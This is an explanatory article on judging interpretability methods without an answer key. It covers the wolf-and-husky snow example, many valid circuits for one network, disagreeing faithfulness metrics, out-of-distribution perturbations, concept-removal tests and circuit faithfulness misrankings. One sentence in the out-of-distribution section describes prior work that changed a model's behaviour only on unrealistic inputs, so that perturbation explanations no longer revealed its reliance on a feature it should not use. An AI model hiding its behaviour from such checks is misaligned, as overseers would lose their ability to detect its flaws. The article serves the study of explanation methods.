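# Evaluating interpretability methods without ground truth: oracles, ranked lists, recall and precision

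## What an explanation claims, and why there is no answer key

A neural network is a large numerical function. A training procedure adjusts its internal settings using examples. Engineers write this procedure but not the rules that the trained network follows, and a network can label photographs or answer questions well without anyone, including its builders, being able to say how. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out. Its tools are explanation methods, which take a trained model and return a claim about what the model's outputs or internal parts depend on or represent.

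Such claims can be wrong. Machine learning researchers normally check a procedure by comparing its results with known correct answers, but for explanations those answers hardly ever exist. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence and one in seven ran a user study. A review by Dembinsky and colleagues, cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), lists more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, which suggests that the field has not agreed on what a good explanation is.

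### Four kinds of claim

Input attribution gives each part of one input a number for its contribution to one output. Rawal and colleagues take a network that predicts diabetes from a patient's measurements and run four attribution methods on one positive prediction. SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others, ranks glucose first and counts the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which uses the slope of the output with respect to each input, also gives weight to glucose but counts body-mass index as evidence for diabetes. The two methods disagree partly because they measure slightly different quantities under the same name, "importance".

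A concept explanation scores how much human-readable concepts matter to a model's outputs, usually for a whole class of outputs. For example, it might give "wing" a high score and "grass" a low one for a classifier's label "plane". Many of these methods show only that the network contains information about wings, not that it uses that information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes such evidence as correlational unless someone also intervenes on the concept.

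Other claims are about a single unit, which is a neuron, direction or learned feature inside the model that yields one number per input. The claim is a short description, such as "this neuron is active inside quotation marks". Barez and colleagues recount that researchers inspecting language networks by hand in the mid-2010s found neurons that track quotes, brackets and line length.

A circuit is a sub-network said to carry out a particular task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, in which some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. A circuit explanation has two parts, where the computation happens and what it computes, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

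### Three things that go by the name of ground truth

Ground truth should mean the correct explanation, known independently of any explanation method. In practice, people use the phrase for three things, all of which appear in one small experiment: the correct labels of the data, a feature someone planted in the training data, and the mechanism the trained model uses.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Its twenty training photographs were hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. In this example, the label is "wolf", the planted feature is snow, and the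 mechanism is something like detecting a pale area low in the picture.

The labels do not show how the classifier makes its decisions. A rule based only on the snow and a rule based only on the animal would both get all twenty training pictures right. Even on the ten test pictures that the researchers later showed to people, which had one wolf off the snow and one husky on it, the classifier got eight right. Someone with only the labels would think it was mediocre at telling wolves from huskies and could not tell that it was detecting snow fairly well.

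Evaluators often make this worse by treating a human-drawn outline of the animal as the correct explanation and scoring each attribution by how well it falls inside the outline. A map that highlights the wolf's face then passes and a map that highlights the snow fails, although the snow map is the correct one. Rawal and colleagues find this practice especially common with images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the true explanation depends on the input $x$ and the model $f$, whereas the outline depends on $x$ and the label $y$, so the outline stays the same when the classifier changes.

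Planted features come closer to ground truth, but a model may not use a feature just because it was planted. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) re-examines an earlier image benchmark whose ground truth depended on whether the model had to use the foreground or the background. A model trained on that data reached high accuracy on the foreground alone, on the background alone and on both together, so the benchmark's ground truth had no basis. The remedy is to build the data so that no model can reach high accuracy without the planted feature. Without that guarantee, a mismatch between the explanation and the planted feature could mean either that the method missed what the model does or that the model never learned the feature. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) takes its title from this difficulty.

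Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rightly distinguish truth about the process that generated the data from truth about the model's own behaviour. They require an explanation to match the model's behaviour, including any spurious correlations it has learned. An explanation of a model can be correct only against this second kind of ground truth, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network.

### Faithful and plausible

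Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. The map that highlights the wolf's face is plausible but unfaithful. The map that highlights the snow is faithful, though it looks a little odd to anyone who hasn't been told about the training pictures.

Many evaluations intended to measure faithfulness measure plausibility instead. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, points out that human annotations record what people expect, which may not be what the model computes. Comparing an explanation with these annotations makes sense only if we assume that a model that answers correctly does so for the intended reason. Some researchers therefore restrict the comparison to predictions that are both correct and confident, but the assumption can still be false for those predictions.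 Eight of the ten wolf-and-husky predictions were correct, and the classifier had used the background for those too.

When an explanation looks strange, such as a map that highlights snow, either the method has failed and the classifier is fine, or the method has worked and the classifier is broken. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that we cannot tell which by inspecting the picture. Explanations are most useful when the model is doing something its builders did not expect, but those are the cases where they score lower on a test of plausibility. Plausibility still matters for other purposes, since an explanation that no one can read is useless, but it should be measured separately and labeled as plausibility.

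### Why nobody can look the mechanism up

Anyone who has a network's file can inspect every weight, but training does not produce a description of what the weights do together that a person can follow. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. To write the answer key by hand, someone would already need to have solved the problem that explanation methods exist to solve.

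Another obstacle would remain even with unlimited effort, because several different explanations can fit the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is $Y = A \lor B$, which is 1 if either node is 1. To find the circuit, we can fix nodes at 0 and check whether the output still equals $X$. It does if we fix only $A$, only $B$, or neither, so three of the four candidate circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly. A preference for small circuits still leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied.

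Stricter tests do break this tie. When $X = 1$ and $A$ is forced to 0, the full network still outputs 1, because $B$ carries the signal, while the circuit $\{A\}$ outputs 0. Forcing $B$ to 0 instead rules out $\{B\}$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. So some of the ambiguity comes from the test rather than the network.

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and was trained to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They enumerated the possible circuits and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also started from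 two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, while training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

These are toy networks, but the evidence so far suggests that language models are not much better in this respect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied three small pre-trained language models on two-step questions, such as one where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Overwriting twelve selected neurons with their values from the first-step question usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In some cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference. This was true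 for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group flipped it in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. The test measured the model's relative preference between two words, and Yavuz did not check these non-overlapping subsets by letting the model write out an answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. The number of candidate sub-networks grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output, and if the model's decision has any margin, they also give the same answer. This proves that such alternatives exist, but not that a search would commonly find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds structurally distinct circuits, in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concludes that they implement identical functions. If that holds generally, the dispute is more about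 which components belong in the explanation than about how the mechanism works.

Descriptions of single units have the same problem. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article could mean "doctor" or "male". Both descriptions fit that data equally well, but only one would imply that the model is biased. Only inputs from outside the training data, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, can distinguish the two.

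If an answer key listed only one of the 85 perfect XOR circuits, the other 84 would be marked wrong. Méloux and colleagues discuss dropping the uniqueness requirement and asking only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or allow someone to control it. They also consider stricter criteria that might rule out more explanations, though in their experiments preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

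### Four concept explanations of one model

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) compares four concept-explanation methods using several of the substitutes for an answer key. One of these is an oracle, a reference explanation fitted to human concept labels. Newer methods exist, but the study is a useful example because of how its tests are designed.

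All four methods need a list of concepts and a probe dataset, which is the set of examples used to compute the explanation. The probe dataset need not be the model's training data. The methods first score each concept on each example, such as how much "wing" there is in a picture. They then combine those scores into one importance score per concept for a given label.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) needs human labels: a set of pictures with wings and a set without. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at some layer of the model, and takes the direction $c$ that points from "no wing" to "wing". The importance of the concept for class $k$ is then the share of that class's examples $X_k$ for which a tiny step along $c$ raises the class score $f_k$. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*,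 write it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla f_k(x)\cdot c > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's activations. If the step raises the "plane" score for 40 of 50 plane pictures, the result is 0.8, and a minute rise counts as much as a large one.

The other three methods replace the human labels with CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, so that the similarity between a picture and the word "wing" can serve as a concept score. O-CBM learns a linear projection that carries each concept's text encoding from CLIP's space into the internal space of the model under study, which gives a concept direction there. It then trains a linear classifier on the resulting concept scores and reports the weights as importances. ("CBM" stands for concept bottleneck model, a network that must make its predictions by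 way of concept scores; both CBM methods here adapt that idea.)

Y-CBM is simpler. It takes CLIP's concept scores as they are and fits a linear model on them to reproduce the predictions of the model under study, again reporting the weights. It uses nothing from the model under study except those predictions.

U-ACE, Piratla and colleagues' method, attaches an error margin to each concept score. The score is $\cos\theta\cos\alpha$ and the margin is $\sin\theta\sin\alpha$, where $\cos\theta$ is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the concept, and $\cos\alpha$ measures how well the best direction inside the explained model reproduces CLIP's scores for that concept over the probe dataset. A Bayesian linear regression then fits the concept weights to the model's class scores, shrinking a weight more strongly towards zero when the concept's average margin is wider.

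Suppose CLIP gives "wing" and "elevator" the same similarity to a picture, 0.3, but the explained model encodes wings well ($\cos\alpha = 0.95$) and elevators badly ($\cos\alpha = 0.2$). "Wing" then gets a score of about 0.29 with a margin of 0.30, while "elevator" gets 0.06 with a margin of 0.93. If those margins are typical of the probe dataset, the regression starts with about a tenth as much variance for the weight on "elevator" as for the weight on "wing". The margin does not cover concepts that CLIP itself represents poorly, which the study leaves to future work.

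The methods do disagree. For a scene classifier's label "runway", the two most important concepts were plane and fuselage under O-CBM, plane and clouds under Y-CBM, and plane and windscreen under U-ACE. Y-CBM's top ten also included "candlestick". This is probably an error, but that judgment rests on what a person expects of a runway, and nobody has examined the classifier's mechanism to confirm that candlesticks play no part in it.

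### Questions an evaluator can still ask

Surveys such as *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) divide the available tests into computer-centred ones, which need no human subjects, and human-centred ones. Between them they allow an evaluator to ask:

- If someone removes or alters what the explanation marks as important, does the model's output change accordingly?
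- Do two explanations rank the same things highly, and do they agree more than two random orderings would?
- How close does a cheap explanation come to a reference that cost far more to make, whether the cost went on human labels, exact computation or retraining?
- When people already know of a feature that the model relies on, does the method report it?
- How much of what the method reports is false, and what does it return when there is nothing to find?
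- Does the description of a neuron cover the inputs that activate it, and leave out the ones that do not?
- Can a person with the explanation predict the model's outputs, or catch its mistakes, better than a person without it?

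## Testing an explanation against the model's own behaviour

Nobody has a known correct explanation of an ordinary network to compare against, but anyone who can run the network can change an input and see how the output changes. If an explanation lists "superb" as the main reason a classifier rated a film review as positive, deleting "superb" should make the rating less positive. Most tests of faithfulness that need no human subjects rest on this idea. These tests differ in what they delete and in what response they count as good, and these differences can change which explanation scores best.

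### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output we want explained, such as the probability of the class it predicts for the input $x$. Suppose an explanation selects a set $R$ of features, for example a few words. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features removed, and $x^{R}$ for the input with everything else removed. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020:

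$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the selected features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, so lower is better, despite the name.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to explanations that give every feature a number. Call the list of numbers $\phi$. The evaluator draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in score that $\phi$ predicts with the change that occurs:

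$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Zero means that every prediction was exact.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature $a$ or feature $b$ is present, and 0 otherwise. Both are present, and the explanation lists only $a$. If we keep only $a$, the output is still 1, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. If we remove $a$, then $b$ keeps the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst possible value for this model. Both scores are correct, because $a$ is enough for this output but the output doesn't depend on $a$. A bare list containing $a$ could mean either that $a$ is enough or that the output depends on it. If the model instead needs both features, removing $a$ drops the output to 0, which gives the best possible comprehensiveness, and keeping only $a$ also drops it to 0, which gives the worst possible sufficiency.

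On the either-or model, infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator samples. If the evaluator only removes one feature at a time, the output never changes, so the best attribution is $(0, 0)$, which would mean neither feature matters. If the evaluator also removes both together, and all three changes are equally likely, the infidelity of $(0, 0)$ rises to 1/3 and the best attribution becomes $(1/3, 1/3)$, with an infidelity of 1/9. No attribution reaches zero infidelity in this case, because a sum of two separate contributions cannot describe an "or".

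These comparisons assume explanations of equal length. An explanation that lists every feature is useless, yet it has perfect sufficiency and usually high comprehensiveness. Evaluators therefore fix the length or average over several lengths. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words.

### Three measures that pick three different winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines this kind of conflict. Two measures are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. The paper uses a single small model to prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity are all rank-non-equivalent to one another.

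The model has four on/off features and scores 20 when all four are on. Switching off only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The proof also uses the score with only two features on, which is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The example compares three attributions. Two of the measures require a set of features, and for these the set is the top two features from each attribution.

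| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero, but the model scores only 1 out of 20 when just that attribution's top two features are switched on. Comprehensiveness ranks the three attributions in the reverse order to infidelity. This happens even though switching a feature on never lowers the model's score. The proof shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

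Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices in the design of any such measure. The comparisons are the altered inputs given to the model. The assessment defines what counts as a favourable response to each input. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging and sometimes by taking a correlation. The researchers rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Two of them, comprehensiveness and an image measure that removes regions in order of importance, share an assessment and an aggregation and differ only in their comparisons.

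In their view, the measures disagree because "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is an incomplete instruction. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features or a vector of numbers doesn't show which claim that is, so the explanation's purpose has to determine it.

### What a refused borrower needs to know

The test case is the letter a lender in the United States sends when it refuses someone credit. The law requires the lender to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing these reasons when the scoring model is complicated. They compare the applicant with an approved reference profile and switch the factors from one to the other in every possible order. Each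 factor's contribution is its average effect on the log-odds of default across those orders. The letter lists the factors with the largest contributions.

An applicant just above the approval line is a better reference profile than an outstanding one, because the letter has to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved, and is meant to help people see where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, although its published illustration uses one at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

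The setting leaves open how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. The bank's method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor, and the letter gives the applicant no reason to check that figure for errors.

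On the same numbers, the first two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, favour different letters. The four factors together add 9.5 to the log-odds. Late payments and inquiries alone retain 5.5 of that, more than any other pair, so the letter citing them has the best sufficiency. But removing those two lowers the log-odds by only 5.5, while removing late payments and credit use lowers it by 7, so a letter citing the latter pair has better comprehensiveness. The first letter is more useful for checking whether the stated reasons could support the refusal, and the second for trying to get it reversed. Shanklin and colleagues don't endorse a rule based on single corrections, because it fails on the either-or model. That model applies one penalty if either of two factors is bad, so when both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, and neither would appear in the letter.

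Other researchers have drawn a harsher conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, who judged that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks. The two camps are partly worried about different faults. On the either-or model, both measures are correct, each for a different question, so it would be unfair to call them unreliable. But if a score changes because the evaluator filled a gap with grey instead of black, thinking about purpose won't fix it. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of filling may be a matter of purpose in some settings and measurement error in others. An organisation that can choose its measure may also be tempted to wait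 until it has seen the scores, so their request that evaluators publish and justify the choice does most good if the choice is made first.

### Inputs the model has never met

These tests all use inputs unlike the realistic ones the model was trained on, such as a sentence with missing words or a photograph with a grey square over a dog's head. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Training leaves the model's behaviour on them more or less to chance, so if the score drops when the dog's head is covered, the cause may be the missing head or the grey square itself.

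People can exploit this weakness deliberately. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja describe earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. On realistic inputs, the model still relied on a feature it should not have used, but explanations based on perturbing inputs no longer revealed this.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways of treating a feature as absent. The evaluator can set it to a fixed reference value such as zero, average the output over values drawn from a reference distribution, or average only over values that are likely given the remaining features. The last option keeps inputs realistic but requires estimating how all the features depend on one another.

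A small case shows how much rides on this. Let the model output feature $A$ and ignore feature $B$. In the data $B$ always equals $A$, and each is 1 half of the time. Take an input where both are 1 and remove $A$:

- With $A$ set to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, and comprehensiveness is 1.
- With $A$ drawn from the data at large, the average output is 0.5, and comprehensiveness is 0.5.
- With $A$ drawn from cases where $B$ is 1, $A$ is always 1, the output doesn't move, and comprehensiveness is 0.

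The first two options use a combination, $A = 0$ with $B = 1$, that never occurs in the data. The third uses only realistic inputs, but it gives the worst score to the one feature the model uses. It also gives perfect sufficiency to an explanation that lists only $B$, which the model ignores. Realistic replacements avoid strange inputs, but the resulting scores reflect correlations in the data instead of the model's behaviour. An evaluator who wants to measure the model's own behaviour may therefore have to accept some strange inputs.

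An older remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The evaluator deletes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how much worse it does. The gaps left by deletion are then part of the new model's training distribution. But the result describes the new model rather than the original. In the case above, a network retrained without $A$ would learn to use $B$ and perform just as well, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that $A$ had not mattered to the original. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their scheme because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

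### Searching for the winning explanation

Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires only the model, the input and the explanation. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) noticed that anyone who can compute the score can therefore search for the explanation that maximises it, without any theory of what importance is.

For some measures the search is trivial. If the measure is whether removing the top-ranked word flips the model's decision, occlusion does best by construction, because it scores each word by how much the prediction changes without it. The search is harder for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah average each over every number of top-ranked words, from none to the whole sentence, so the score depends on the full ranking. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their data, has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings,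 too many to try. Their beam search tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries every remaining word in second place, prunes again, and continues until every word is ranked. It can prune partial rankings because the score is a sum in which each term depends only on the words ranked so far.

They ran this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the target. The table gives those two scores, and its last two columns give the results of a check on planted features. For that check, they gave the reviews random labels and inserted a telltale sentence such as "Surely recommend it!", so a model could do well only by using the inserted text. The columns show the share of inserted words that each method ranked at the top, first when both classes had a telltale sentence and then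 when only one did.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Planted words found, both classes | Planted words found, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The search scored best on the measure it optimises and ran slightly faster than LIME. A simpler version that kept only one partial order at a time still scored higher than LIME, in less than a tenth of the time.

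Zhou and Shah expected the objection that a search of this kind would exploit quirks of the scoring formula, but they found little sign of this. The search was generally competitive with the other methods on four other measures, and it flipped the decision by removing the smallest share of words (25.2 percent, against 28.1 for LIME). When they shuffled the rankings with random noise, its scores fell a little faster than those of the other methods but mostly stayed ahead. The random order scored best on one of the four measures, which Zhou and Shah attributed to a fundamental flaw in that measure.

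Beating LIME on comprehensiveness can't establish that a new method's notion of importance captures what the model does, although new methods are often defended this way. A search that has no notion of importance beats them all. A low score doesn't show that a method fails to capture what the model does, either. The plain gradient does badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, yet when both classes had telltale sentences, it found more planted words than the search did. Zhou and Shah's explanation is that the model learned the contrast between positive and negative telltale sentences, which deletion never recreates because deleting a positive one doesn't put a negative one in its place.

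The evidence is more favourable to the measures themselves. Random orders do far worse than any real method, and explanations that the search found by optimising the two scores do reasonably well on tests they were not optimised for. Zhou and Shah's experiments cover only one sentiment dataset, though, and they delete words outright and set aside the question of strange inputs. The score still shows how deletion affects the output, but not whether an explanation is correct. Zhou and Shah even recommend the search as an explanation method in its own right. They also point out that any explanation method can in turn become a measure, if we score explanations by how close they come to its results. The method will always score best on the measure derived from it.

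### Removing a concept from a hidden state

A concept such as "wing" is harder to remove cleanly than a word because it has no clear boundary. Kumar and Ahuja found that nearly every team proposing a new method for discovering concepts also introduced its own way of testing it. Some teams grey out the pixels that belong to the concept, or paint over them with plausible background. One team zeroes the model's weights instead. CRAFT works on the hidden state, the list of numbers that passes from one layer of the network to the next. It rewrites that state as a set of concept scores, sets one score to zero, turns the scores back into a hidden state and runs the rest of the network on it.

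Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows whether zero means "absent", or whether the operation leaves the other concepts unchanged. One reason to doubt the second is that concept directions can overlap. Suppose "wing" is the direction $(1, 0)$ in a two-number hidden state and "sky" is $(0.8, 0.6)$, since the two often appear together. For the state $(1, 0.5)$, projecting onto each direction gives a wing score of 1 and a sky score of 1.1. Removing the wing component changes the state to $(0, 0.5)$ and reduces the sky score to 0.3, so the operation also removes most of the sky. The new state may also be one that no photograph produces, which is the same out-of-distribution problem in the hidden state instead of the input. Kumar and Ahuja argue these points from earlier work on input attribution and do not test them on concepts.

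Their alternative deletes nothing. It asks whether the explanation, taken at its word, reproduces the model's outputs. If $z_{i,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ on an image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$, the explanation implies a class score of

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

The SURF measure compares these implied scores with the real ones across every class. One version converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

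The measures were tested on explanations whose relative quality was known in advance. A network's last layer is a weighted sum, so its own weights form a perfect explanation, and randomising the importances should make the score worse. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An older measure, from the method ICE, still gave a perfect score with random importances, because its formula never uses them. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a helper network with a million parameters to turn concept scores back into hidden states. In one version, the perfect explanation matched the model's top class 9 percent of the time, while the fully random one matched it 97.6 percent of the time. The failures of the ICE and ConceptSHAP measures are real, but SURF's success is partly built in, because its formula is the last layer's formula.

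Of seven concept-discovery methods tested on an image classifier, with five concepts for each class, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest error. It represents a hidden state using a few active features from a large dictionary. Its error was 0.195, meaning that about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. The other six methods had errors from 0.384 to 0.932. CRAFT's implied scores picked the model's top class for 90.6 percent of images, yet its error was 0.878, so a method can usually match the top class and still get the probabilities badly wrong. On a different network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's explanation was off by an average of 3.67 years and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

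Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. That is a strong reading, because SURF treats the importances as exact weights in a sum that covers every class, while most of these methods find their concepts from images of one class at a time. Kumar and Ahuja themselves give this as a reason for the large errors. SURF also penalises importances that were offered only as a ranking for not being exact weights. The errors are serious for anyone who does read the importances as weights. SURF covers only the last layer, because earlier layers are not connected to the output by a simple sum.

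### Circuits with a reference to compare against

With circuits, researchers can check a faithfulness score's ranking of candidates against other evidence about which is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fourteen tasks that come with a reference circuit. Ten are in small networks that other researchers built to contain a specified computation. The other four are in pre-trained language models, where earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand, such as the one for completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

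To score a circuit, the evaluator runs the network but replaces every signal that comes from outside the circuit. The replacement can be the signal from a different prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts, or zero. Faithfulness is how closely the resulting output probabilities match those of the intact network. Geng and colleagues compare faithfulness with a separate measure, $Q$. For most tasks, $Q$ is how often the circuit, always run with resampling, gives the same answer as the intact network on fresh prompts. They count a misranking when one of two circuits of equal size has the higher $Q$ but the other has the higher faithfulness score.

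Running four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task gave 1,680 circuits. On the language-model tasks, with resampling, faithfulness ranked the worse of two circuits from the same method above the better one in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. Random choice would get about half the pairs wrong, so the score carries information. The errors were also small, averaging between about 1 and 2 percentage points of $Q$.

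Replacement with averages or zeros gave worse results than resampling. With all four methods pooled, the rate on the language-model tasks was 18.0 percent under resampling, 27.6 percent under averages and 41.2 percent under zeros. In the built networks, the corresponding rates were 8.7, 12.0 and 28.9 percent. Two other scoring formulas gave similar rates under resampling on the language-model tasks, so the formula is not the main cause.

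The same thing happened without any discovery method when Geng and colleagues swapped some parts of the reference circuits for outside ones, keeping the size fixed. On the year-completion task, faithfulness measured with zeros misranked 53.4 percent of pairs, no better than chance, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse by 25.5 points on average. In one of the built networks, the same measure ranked an edited circuit above the known mechanism 71.7 percent of the time.

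Their explanation is that the replacements disturb the circuit under test. Its parts still compute, but on inputs they would not normally receive, and a circuit that happens to be robust to those inputs can score higher than one that better reproduces what the network does. To check this, they chose 100 misranked pairs with a clear gap in $Q$, left both circuits unchanged, and restored the original signals on some of the outside connections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher. Restoring about 5 percent of the outside connection groups was enough in 60 of them. The search had up to fifty attempts at each pair, which makes success easier, but a restoration counted only if it also worked on fresh prompts.

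$Q$ is not ground truth either, because it tests behaviour. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can score well on it by computing answers in a way the network never does. $Q$ also uses resampling, so some of the extra misranking when zeros or averages are used instead comes from comparing scores made under different conditions. A hand-made reference circuit can also be a poor standard. The published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with the network on only 34 percent of fresh answers, and three of the four automated methods found circuits that did slightly better on average.

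## Comparing two ranked lists

The tests in the last section score an explanation by running the model again. An evaluator can also compare two explanations, such as a new method's and an older one's, a low-compute one and a high-compute reference, or two from separate runs of the same method. This requires no further access to the model, but it requires a common scale, which explanation methods rarely share.

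### From scores to ranks

TCAV, Y-CBM and U-ACE score on different scales, so subtracting one method's score from another's gives a meaningless number. TCAV's scores are fractions between 0 and 1. Y-CBM's are regression weights, which ranged from −75.4 to 21.9 in one small experiment by Piratla and colleagues. U-ACE divides the mean of each weight by its standard deviation.

Input attribution has the same problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, and 24 of them said scores from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP reports contributions that add up to a predicted probability.

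The usual remedy is to keep the order and discard the scores. Piratla and colleagues sort the concepts by score and replace each score with the concept's position divided by the number of concepts. With 730 concepts, the top concept gets 1/730 and the last gets 1.

Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between them. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 become ranks 1, 2 and 3, so the gap of 0.01 counts as much as the gap of 0.79. If a second run gives 0.89, 0.90 and 0.10, the top two items swap ranks although their scores have barely changed.

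Ranking also loses the sign of each score, with effects that depend on how the evaluator sorts. Krishna and colleagues sort by absolute size, which puts strong evidence for a loan refusal next to strong evidence against it. One of their interviewees had seen two explanations of the same refusal, one counting a bankruptcy towards it and the other against it. Ranked by absolute size, the two could be identical. Sorting by signed value avoids this, but it puts the strongest evidence against an output at the very bottom, below everything the model ignores.

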